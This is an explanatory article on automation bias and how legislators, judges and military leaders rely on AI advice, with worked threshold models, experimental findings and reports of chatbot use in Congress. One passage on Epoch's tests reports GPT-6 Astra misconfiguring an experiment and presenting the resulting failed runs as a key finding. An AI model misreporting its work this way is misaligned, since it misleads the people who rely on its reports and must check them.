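# Automation bias and trust in AI advice among legislators and other public decision-makers

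## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Psychologists first described it in the 1990s among pilots, and later researchers found it in hospitals, government offices and armed forces. It has become a political question because legislators, ministers, judges and commanders, and the staff who brief them, now get part of their analysis from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it comes from decision-support systems, software that gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Some comes from large language models (LLMs), which produce text in answer to a prompt and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hardly any experiments have tested sitting legislators, so most of the evidence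 comes from studies of other groups, such as pilots, doctors, caseworkers, military cadets and students.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a member votes on a bill based on an AI summary that lists the exemption for small firms at 500 employees, although the bill on the member's desk sets it at 50. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an office relies on software to find amendments that affect the district, and nobody there reads the amendments themselves, so nobody notices when the software misses one that ends a local hospital's grant.

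The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given better results. For example, a committee chair might set aside a revenue model that has been more accurate than the chair's own forecasts for five straight years, and again produce a worse forecast. Decision-makers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows.

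### From the cockpit to the clinic

The phrase "automation bias" comes from a study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight. The pilots made both omission and commission errors, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009). In 1996, Mosier and Linda Skitka treated the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance, a mental shortcut in which the pilot looks at the computer instead of the other instruments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still uses their phrase to define the bias.

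In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a laboratory experiment with students rather than pilots, using a task that imitated cockpit monitoring. Some students had an automated aid and others did not. The researchers told the aided group that the aid could fail and that every other instrument was 100% reliable. The aided students gave more correct responses than the unaided students while the aid worked. They made more errors than the unaided students when the aid sometimes failed, and many followed it even when the other instruments contradicted it.

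The instruction about the instruments established in advance which source to believe, so a student who sided with the aid against the gauges was clearly wrong. Most later studies have lacked such a clear standard, and very few questions before a legislature can be checked against a source that is always right.

Skitka and her co-authors attributed the errors to complacency, meaning reduced vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues thought this explanation was too simple, and that even the word "over-reliance" misled designers by placing the fault in the user. They cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who argued that operators often know a tool is unreliable but depend on it anyway because they need their attention for other work. An overloaded legislative aide may rely on a tool for the same reason.

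Alberdi and colleagues drew their evidence from breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images and an expert reader decides whether to recall the patient. Earlier studies had found the software helpful or harmless on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and that it could do harm even when readers reported mistrusting it. They suggest several ways a reader might miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching too early, or may treat the absence of a mark as a sign of health, although the designers gave it no such meaning. The reader may also come to require stronger signs before recalling a patient whose image the software has not marked. This is a change in the action threshold, the probability of a threat or benefit above which a decision-maker chooses to act. False alarms can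 also cause harm without any deference to the software, by taking up time the reader needs for the rest of the image.

By then the idea had spread well beyond aviation. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research from several fields with a focus on health care. Most studies showed that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced. A tool can still be worth having even if it causes some errors.

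*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 papers selected from 890, including 6 from health care. Human factors specialists had held that the bias appears only when people do several tasks at once. The review found it in single tasks too, typically ones that involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and in which the machine's answer was laborious to verify. Reading a policy briefing is much more like these tasks than like working in a busy cockpit. Few of the studies statistically compared errors with those of a control group working without the machine, which is necessary to distinguish errors the machine caused from those people would have made alone.

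Better AI may not eliminate these errors. In a passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made significantly more of them with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low, probably because users who occasionally encounter failures keep looking for them. Kahn and colleagues take the result to mean that higher accuracy itself makes the bias more likely. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the two kinds of automation differed in steadiness as well as in average accuracy.

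A more reliable tool does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, even if its users check it less. Suppose a tool errs in 20 of 100 cases and its user catches half of the errors, so 10 get through. Its replacement errs in only 5 cases, but the user has stopped checking and catches none. The number of bad decisions still falls from 10 to 5. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the remaining 5 do.

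### Measuring how far people follow advice

For questions with a numerical answer, psychologists use a measure called weight on advice. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. Then:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a legislator guesses that a housing subsidy will cost $200 million a year. An AI system puts it at $300 million, and the legislator settles on $260 million. The weight given to the advice is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.6, meaning that the legislator moved 60% of the way toward the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means the person adopted it, and a negative number means the person moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

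Whether a weight of 0.6 is too high or too low in a single case depends on the outcome. If the subsidy ends up costing $290 million, the legislator should have moved 90% of the way to the adviser's estimate, and if it costs $210 million, only 10%. Over many estimates, if the errors of the person and the adviser are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the legislator's errors have a standard deviation of $60 million and the adviser's have one of $20 million, that weight is 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 0.9, so a legislator who splits the difference relies on the adviser far too little.

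Many decisions are a choice between two answers. For these, the natural tool is a table that counts how often the person followed right advice, rejected right advice, followed wrong advice and rejected wrong advice. The table below gives these counts for two imaginary officials, A and B, who each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an adviser who is right 90 times.

| What happened | What it counts as | Official A | Official B |
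|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | Appropriate reliance | 88 | 81 |
| Followed wrong advice | Error, possibly automation bias | 2 | 9 |
| Rejected right advice | Error, possibly algorithm aversion | 2 | 9 |
| Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate reliance | 8 | 1 |
| Total errors | | 4 | 18 |

Both officials followed the advice 90% of the time. A study that reported only that figure would not show that B made more than four times as many errors as A. B did no better than someone who rejects one piece of advice in ten at random. The table also raises doubt about a claim by Kahn and colleagues that high automation bias entails low algorithm aversion. The claim must hold for a person who follows nearly everything, but B followed nine wrong answers out of ten and still rejected nine right ones.

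Omission errors fit the same table if the absence of a warning counts as advice. Alberdi and colleagues treat it this way, using Joachim Meyer's distinction between *complying*, which means acting on a warning, and *relying*, which means doing nothing because no warning came. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

### Why following often is not the same as bias

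An official working alone might be right 60% of the time, while the same adviser is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 yes-or-no questions, both would be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. Only the adviser would be right on 36, and only the official on 6.

The official makes 40 errors if they never follow the advice and 10 if they always follow it. Always following the advice therefore cuts errors by three quarters, although a 100% rate looks alarming in a headline. The advice corrects 36 answers that the official would have got wrong and spoils 6 that the official would have got right.

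Checking the advice can do better, but only if the check is good. Suppose the official forms a view before seeing the advice, then looks harder at the 42 questions where the two disagree. The official will still miss the 4 errors that the two share, because nothing prompts a second look at them. On the 42 questions, accuracy depends on how often the second look finds the right answer.

| What the official does | Errors in 100 questions |
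|---|---|
| Never follows the advice | 40 |
| Always follows the advice | 10 |
| Checks disagreements, and the check is right 60% of the time | about 21 |
| Checks disagreements, and the check is right 95% of the time | about 6 |
| Checks disagreements, and the check is always right | 4 |

When the official and the adviser disagree, the adviser is right 6 times in 7, or about 86% of the time, so checking is more accurate than deferring to the adviser only if the check is right more often than that. An official who just reconsiders, with no new information, is unlikely to reach 86% and will probably do worse than one who defers. An official who reads the statute or calls the agency may well exceed it.

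The definition of automation bias mentions evidence because an official who always follows AI advice may be acting sensibly if no better source is available. The same behaviour is a bias if the official has the bill open on the desk and it contradicts the AI summary. Cases in between depend on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm an error would do, and researchers seldom measure either.

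The calculation also depends on knowing what the official thought before seeing the advice. A person who gives the same wrong answer as a machine may have reached it independently, as happened with the 4 shared errors above. Some experiments therefore record an answer before showing the advice. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then could change their answers. This design is a good way to isolate the effect of advice, but it may overstate how independent people are in practice, because in many offices the AI's memo arrives before anyone has formed a view.

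### Trust in words and reliance in practice

These measures record observed reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output. Stated trust is a person's answer to a question such as "How reliable do you find this system?" Alberdi and colleagues cite studies in which people's ratings of their trust in a tool strongly predicted how often they used it. But using a tool often is not the same as following it when it is wrong, and the mammogram readers could report mistrust of the software while their decisions shifted with it. A survey in which most members of a parliament call AI untrustworthy is therefore weak evidence that they would catch its mistakes, and a survey in which they are enthusiastic about AI does not prove that they would defer to it.

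### How good the advice is now

How much reliance is warranted depends on the quality of the advice, which in late 2026 varies greatly from task to task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives leading models sample tasks from its staff's work and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees. The work includes planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and is similar to that of a legislature's research service. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), those two models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led with an average score of 65%.

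That score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that the model is right 65% of the time, and it cannot be used in the calculations above. Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failed task because Epoch would reject such work from a human or send it back. They dropped a basic charting task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

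In that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen a precise figure with a plausible but wrong explanation, and would have had to check the settings to find the fault. Lyell and Coiera linked this kind of laborious verification to automation bias.

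Results are similar for fiscal questions. One benchmark tests whether models can find answers in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got each of the other questions wrong at least once, so an office that asks a question only once cannot tell whether the model would answer it correctly every time.

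These tests don't measure how well a legislator or a hurried aide would answer the same question without AI. A flawed AI analysis may still be better than the one the office would otherwise have had.

### Why a legislator is not a pilot

The four-way table needs a right answer. Questions about altitude or engine fire in a cockpit usually have one, but a vote on a housing bill depends on values as well as facts, and two members who take the same advice and vote in opposite ways may both be reasoning well. In a legislature, the table therefore works only for the factual parts of a decision, such as what a clause repeals or what a programme cost last year. Weight on advice still works for any numerical estimate, but it can show only that a member changed their estimate, not whether they should have.

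Legislators also get slower feedback than pilots. A pilot who trusts a faulty aid tends to find out during the flight, while a legislator may wait years to learn whether a revenue forecast was sound. The legislator may never learn it if the law changes in the meantime or if nobody can say what would have happened without it. This leaves little basis for judging how accurate an adviser is, and so for deciding how far to follow it. Occasional visible failures seem to keep people alert when they use automation whose reliability varies, but legislators may never see such failures.

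A member often reads a memo by an aide who read an AI system's analysis, and the memo may not mention the system. The member is then trusting the aide, perhaps with good reason, and the aide has decided whether to check the analysis. Staff can catch errors, but several aides who consult the same model are not independent checks on one another, and the calculations above assumed independence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sorts the causes of the bias into the user, the design of the system, and the policies of the organisation around it. The organisation probably matters more in a legislature than in most experiments, which put one person in front of one screen and so resemble the aide's situation more than the member's.

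## How trust in AI analysis could change when policymakers act

Trust in AI analysis can change a policymaker's decision by changing either how likely a threat seems or how likely it must be before the policymaker acts. These two effects need different remedies, but observers cannot tell from the decision alone which one occurred. A simple model helps to separate them.

### The action threshold

Suppose a government must decide whether to strike a neighbour that may be preparing to attack. If the threat is real, striking gains B, the harm it prevents. If the threat is false, striking costs C, the harm of an unnecessary war. With p as the probability that the threat is real, striking has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C compared with holding back. That is positive when

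p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. The same formula applies to closing schools before an epidemic or guaranteeing deposits at a bank that may soon fail.

Suppose an unnecessary war does three times as much harm as a justified strike prevents, so B = 1 and C = 3. The threshold for striking is then 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. Ministers estimate p at 0.30 from the government's own intelligence, so they hold back.

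Then an AI warning system raises an alert. It detects 80% of real attack preparations and gives a false alarm in 20% of cases where nothing is happening. In 1,000 situations like this one, 300 threats would be real and 700 false. The system would raise 240 correct alerts and 140 false ones, so the probability that this alert is correct is 240 / 380, or 0.63. The alert has more than doubled p, but p is still below 0.75, so ministers should hold back.

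Suppose ministers wrongly believe that the system detects 95% of real preparations and gives false alarms only 5% of the time. They would expect 285 correct alerts and 35 false ones, which puts p at 0.89, so they would strike. They would expect striking after every alert in the 1,000 situations to bring a net gain of 285 − (3 × 35) = 180, but the true result would be 240 − (3 × 140) = −180, a net loss.

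Finally, suppose ministers know exactly how accurate the system is but expect other people to blame the machine for a mistaken strike. The loss they would feel from a mistake falls from 3 to 1.5, and the threshold falls to 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.60, so a probability of 0.63 is now enough for them to order the strike. The country would still bear the full loss of 3, so the strike has an expected value of about −0.47.

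| Situation | Probability of a real threat, as ministers see it | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers know the system's accuracy and feel the full cost | 0.63 | 0.75 | Hold back |
| Ministers overrate the system's accuracy | 0.89 | 0.75 | Strike |
| Ministers expect the machine to take the blame | 0.63 | 0.60 | Strike |

Accurate figures on the system's error rates would have stopped the ministers who overrated it, but not the ministers who expected to escape blame, because those ministers already had them.

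A lower threshold can also be justified. If AI made strikes more precise, so that a mistaken strike killed fewer people and was less likely to start a war, the harm from a mistake (C) would actually have fallen, and ministers should act on weaker evidence.

In a legislature, each member has a threshold, which is how probable the threat must be before they vote for the strike. Say five members vote on whether to authorise it, and their thresholds are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. Only one votes in favour if they all put the probability at 0.63, but four vote in favour if they all rely on the same system, overrate its alert and put the probability at 0.89.

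### Blame and the moral buffer

Policymakers who rely on AI analysis might feel less troubled by their mistakes, even if no outsider ever blamed the machine. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people detach themselves ethically from their actions. Distance from the victim contributes to this buffer, as does an unconscious tendency to hold the computer responsible.

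One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation. Cummings feared that overworked staff would start following it by default because it had so often been right, and would tell themselves that the computer had made the decision to end life support. Cummings also thought that the cheerful cartoon dog used as the help feature in a military planning tool could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

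Cummings does not test this argument, and the evidence for it is indirect. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight. Those participants took orders from a human experimenter, so the result supports the point about distance but not the point about blaming a machine. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but people can believe this without taking more risks as a result.

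A buffer that reduced the weight ministers gave to B and C by the same proportion would not change the threshold. If they felt only half of each, the threshold would be 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), which is still 0.75. The threshold changes only if the AI makes one kind of mistake easier to bear than the other, which a recommendation can do.

The formal model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) assumes that people face an extra personal penalty when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. For example, a judge might release a defendant whom an algorithm recommended jailing, and face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime.

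In the strike example, suppose that ministers would face an extra 1 in blame for ignoring a correct alert. The threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60, the same as when the felt harm of an unnecessary war was halved. If the system instead gives an all-clear, and ministers would face an extra 1 in blame for a needless strike against its advice, the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. The same system can therefore make its users more willing to act after an alert and less willing after an all-clear.

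McLaughlin and Spiess show that such penalties make people follow recommendations even when their private information should have led them to a different decision. They suggest that designers could reduce the harm by having the algorithm give no recommendation in the least certain cases.

### Scores that hide uncertainty

Deterrence depends partly on leaders' fear of what they cannot foresee. Syed Ali Abbas, a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, argues that AI could weaken that fear. AI systems turn incomplete and contradictory intelligence into rankings, probabilities and recommended actions. Leaders may then feel that the analysis has resolved more uncertainty than it has, and so accept more military risk.

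The strike example illustrates how showing ministers a single number could have this effect. Suppose their screen puts the probability of a real threat at 0.89, which is correct if the warning system works as advertised. The system's engineers, however, think there is an even chance that the neighbour has learned to fool it, which would make its alerts no better than a coin toss. Averaging the two possibilities gives a detection rate of 72.5% and a false-alarm rate of 27.5%, which lowers p to 0.53, so ministers who knew about the engineers' doubt would hold back.

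False precision also makes checking seem less worthwhile. When p is 0.89, there is an 11% chance of a mistake with a loss of 3, so a perfectly reliable check is worth about 0.33. When p is 0.99, the same check is worth only 0.03. If checking means a day's delay with a loss of 0.1, ministers who see 0.89 should wait for the check, but those who see 0.99 will think it isn't worth the delay.

Ministers can also receive the same evidence twice. Suppose two AI systems analyse the same satellite images and both raise an alert. If each has an 80% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, ministers who treat the alerts as independent will put p at 0.87 and strike. But if the second system has only repeated what the first found in the images, p is still 0.63. Ministers could therefore start a war because their briefing mentioned both alerts but not their shared source.

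Abbas also worries about how leaders estimate the consequences of acting. A model may predict the physical effects of a strike accurately, but the enemy's response depends on politics and on how each side interprets the other. Leaders who mistake a prediction of physical effects for a prediction of the enemy's response may believe that they can control escalation. If they halve their estimate of C for that reason, the threshold falls to 0.60 because they have underestimated the harm the war would do, even though they have not escaped any blame.

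### When limited capacity was the restraint

AI can also increase the use of force without changing anyone's beliefs or sense of responsibility. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) starts from the fact that international humanitarian law forbids some attacks but does not require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they cannot attack them all.

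AI removes part of that limit. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this erodes restraint. An army could cause far more destruction while obeying the law and judging every target correctly.

Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open the major question of whether armies in bitter urban wars would be much less destructive without these systems, or would attack as widely as their human analysts allowed. One response Shereshevsky and Shany consider is to tighten the proportionality rule, for instance by presuming a strike illegal if it relies on such a system and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit.

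Scarcity can also affect how much evidence decision-makers require before acting. An army that can make only 100 strikes gives up one target whenever it attacks another, so it saves its strikes for the targets with the strongest evidence. If it can make thousands, it can act on weaker evidence without giving up another target.

The same could happen in civilian government. A tax agency with enough staff for 1,000 audits a year will choose the most suspicious firms. If software lets it open 100,000, somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies an audit. The legislature may never have decided this, because the agency had too few staff for the question to arise.

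### When trust delays action or prevents a mistake

Trust in an AI system can also lead policymakers into an omission error, where they fail to act when they should. Suppose spies and diplomats put the probability of an attack at 0.95, but the system raises no alert. A system that detects 80% of real threats misses one in five, so the lack of an alert should lower the probability only to 0.83, and ministers should still strike. If they instead believe the system detects 95% of threats and has a 5% false alarm rate, they will lower the probability to 0.50 and wait while the neighbour prepares.

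But an all-clear can also prevent a mistaken war. Suppose an unreliable informant has persuaded ministers that the probability is 0.80, which is enough for them to strike. If the system with 80% detection gives no warning, and ministers interpret this correctly, the probability falls to 0.50 and they do not strike. Ministers who ignored the system because they distrust machines would go to war based on the informant's claim.

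Trust in AI could therefore lead to more wars if systems mostly warn of threats that other sources don't report, or to fewer if they mostly find no threat when other sources report one. The effect also depends on whether the systems' assessments are correct.

### The argument over decisions to go to war

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of 13 articles on how AI could influence the decision to start a war. Most debate about military AI concerns weapons and targeting during a war. The paper describes two ways AI could influence the decision. A state could automate part of its self-defence, such as its response to cyberattacks, and so begin a conflict without any human choosing to. Or leaders could make the decision themselves with the help of AI predictions and recommendations.

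Erskine and Miller think that AI will soon contribute directly to such decisions, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Their evidence is that intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information, and that contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested a tool for predicting enemy attacks. They also cite agreements from late 2024 in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI offered their models for national security work through defence and technology companies.

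They worry most that leaders will mistake fluent text for considered judgment. Leaders might then defer to the system more and treat it as something that can bear responsibility, which would let them "off the moral hook". In the strike example, if the system recommended force, greater deference would raise p and a weaker sense of responsibility would lower the felt C, so both effects would make a strike more likely.

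Erskine and Miller base part of this case on the claim that language models only imitate reasoning, but the concern holds even if that claim is wrong. A system that reasons very well could still have little evidence about what a foreign leader intends, and its report would read just as smoothly as if it had more.

McCauley (2026) similarly argues in *Promise or peril* that wider use of AI in decision support could change armed forces' calculations about violence and targeting, and with them the norms and thresholds of war. Shereshevsky is more sceptical that people will defer to AI. People are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, and in an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues, participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system.

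International rules have barely begun to address the problem. Fifty-one countries signed a declaration on military AI in 2023, but according to Erskine and Miller, it deals only with weapons systems. The "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul lists a lower threshold of conflict among the risks of military AI, but it is not binding.

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The agreement rules out a launch that no human ordered, but AI analysis could still influence the person who gives the order.

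Some writers think better prediction could make war less likely. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay based on a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, begins with a standard puzzle in international relations. War is so wasteful that both sides would usually be better off with a settlement, yet they sometimes fail to reach one. One explanation is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has reason to bluff about it. Accurate prediction could make bluffing harder.

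As weak support, the essay cites Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke's finding that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many casualties. But a country that expects others to predict its behaviour has a reason to become more secretive or less predictable, which the essay gives as an objection to its own argument.

The essay also suggests that AI will favour defence over the next 5 to 15 years, because early warning makes surprise attacks less likely to succeed. Abbas also accepts that better surveillance and early warning can strengthen deterrence. But the essay notes that governments publicise defensive uses of AI and hide offensive ones, so anyone relying on public sources may overestimate the benefit to defenders. It adds that a great power might need fewer resources to attack a small one if it could predict the small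 one's moves.

A reader of the essay objected that leaders sometimes gain from wars that harm their countries. A dictator might start a war to suppress dissent at home, and could benefit even if the country lost. In that case B and C measure the dictator's personal gains and losses, so a more accurate forecast of how the country will fare may not change the decision.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that leaders should use AI to map the many ways a crisis could develop, not to predict how a war will end. Keay gives language models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then runs scenarios such as a US–China conflict over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times under different conditions. In these runs, the first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war, rather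 than when it faced national collapse.

Keay reports that exercises with human players pointed to the same conclusion. This agreement is weaker evidence because Keay had drawn on human exercises to design the simulations.

Keay and Abbas both fear that leaders will be too confident in a simple account of how a war will go. Keay expects AI to make such accounts harder to believe by showing many alternatives, while Abbas expects it to make them more convincing. Which of these happens may depend largely on how staff summarise the results. If 870 of 1,000 simulated crises end without nuclear weapons, a busy aide may write that the chance of avoiding nuclear war is 87%. That figure is only the share of runs that ended that way under one set of models and assumptions, and the real probability could be very different.

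### What researchers have tested

No study has tested any of these routes on leaders deciding whether to go to war. Overrating a machine's accuracy has the most evidence, because many experiments have found people following a machine's wrong advice. The moral buffer, the loss of restraint and the claim that AI scores make war leaders overconfident are still arguments rather than findings. Studies of other kinds of decisions provide some direct evidence that a machine's output can change how people weigh risks and costs.

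The closest experiment is by Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They recruited 2,140 members of the US public online. About half considered whether to release criminal defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, such as a 30% chance that an applicant would not repay, but no recommended decision.

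To separate beliefs about risk from thresholds for decisions, Green and Chen asked some participants only to estimate the risk in each case and others only to make the decision. Asking the same people to do both would have made everyone think about risk, including those who saw no score. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each case as the risk the decision-makers had perceived.

In the loan setting, the scores lowered participants' average estimate of the risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if people had weighed risk as before. Instead, it rose to 23.2%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

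Green and Chen's coefficients imply that when participants saw the computer's risk scores, the perceived risk at which they were typically as likely to reject a loan as approve it fell from about 69% to about 52%. If rejecting the loan counts as acting on the threat, that is a large fall in the threshold for action. Blame is unlikely to explain it, since the computer made no recommendation. The scores may simply have drawn attention to risk.

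In the bail setting, the equivalent figure hardly changed. It was about 46% without the scores and 45% with them. But decisions followed perceived risk more closely when participants saw the scores. They were about 6 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and about 9 points more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. Other considerations, such as the harm that jail does to a defendant and their family, therefore had less influence.

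In the simulations, this shift reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Different incentives could also explain the loan result. Green and Chen paid a bonus for accurate risk estimates but not for decisions, so the people who estimated risk had more reason to study the scores. If the decision-makers studied the scores less closely, they may have rejected applicants because they still believed them to be risky, rather than because they had lowered their threshold for rejection.

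The participants were also members of the public making imaginary decisions. Green and Chen emphasise this but still expect some similarity with professionals, because other studies have found that judges and financial professionals are open to many of the same influences. Legislators, who have to defend their choices to voters, might react differently.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) also provides evidence from real decisions, though by judges. Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, but Albright estimates that the recommendation increased these lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

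Albright's explanation is that judges became more lenient because they expected less blame for a release that went wrong if they had followed a recommendation. The court records do not include the judges' reasons, so other explanations are possible. Some judges, for example, may have followed the recommendation because the state legislature had set it and they took it as a statement of what lawmakers wanted.

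Elections may make officials more reluctant to override a warning. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate at which defendants missed court or committed new offences before trial changed little. McLaughlin and Spiess's model would predict the change in judges' decisions if the penalty for ignoring a correct warning grows as an election approaches, although judges may also fear that voters will punish any release that goes badly, whatever the algorithm recommended.

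## Surveys and reports of how legislators use and rate AI

Legislators and their staff use chatbots to summarise bills, research unfamiliar subjects, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments and bills. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, surveys and spending records, which show that the tools are common but seldom show whether anyone followed wrong advice. The best evidence on what policymakers want from AI is an experiment with 813 Italian policymakers, who preferred AI analysis that experts had reviewed. In the US Congress, some offices pass on chatbot text that nobody there seems to have read closely.

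### What members of Congress and their staff do with chatbots

The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and obtained both chambers' internal AI policies for a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Senator Tommy Tuberville described asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. He compared it to talking to an expert but admitted that you can't tell whether the answers are fully correct. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes while he was working on a housing bill that later passed. One aide uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and a subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them.

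Most of these uses produce text or background information, but at least one office has built something closer to a decision-support system. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Representative Keith Self's staff made a tool that summarises newly introduced bills and recommends strategies for the House floor, for less than a dollar per analysis. The chairman praised the low cost, but how often the recommendations are good, or how often Self follows them, can't be judged from it.

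In the best-known incident, in June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use AI. The New Republic's headline, *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*, overstated the evidence, since the stray words were in the summary and not in the amendment itself. According to Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress*, Luna first seemed to confirm in a post that Claude had at least edited a bill, then replaced the post with one that mentioned only the summary.

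The incident shows that nobody in the office read the summary's first line carefully before filing the summary, but not that the summary misdescribed the amendment or that any other member relied on it. It is also a poor guide to how common such lapses are, because an equally unread summary without the time stamp would have attracted no attention.

### The chambers' rules

The House adopted a general AI policy in September 2024. According to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024), the chief administrative officer reviews each tool for particular uses, and the Committee on House Administration then decides whether to approve it. The committee kept its principles general so that each office could adapt them to its own work.

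Current House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. They may use it to write a first draft of a bill. The rule that a human must finalise the bill is hard to enforce, because an aide who approves a draft without reading it still formally complies.

The Senate was more cautious at first. In 2023 it allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. It later cleared Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The notice to staff suggested using Copilot to summarise information, prepare briefing material and conduct research and analysis, so Senate administrators now recommend AI for work that shapes a member's view of an issue. Claude is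 approved in the House but not in the Senate. In April 2026 the Senate's security staff were assessing about 40 more tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

Most of the staffers who spoke to the Post did not know the rules. A former senior House aide called the office's practice a "free-for-all". Nobody the reporters asked could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking the rules. Neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools.

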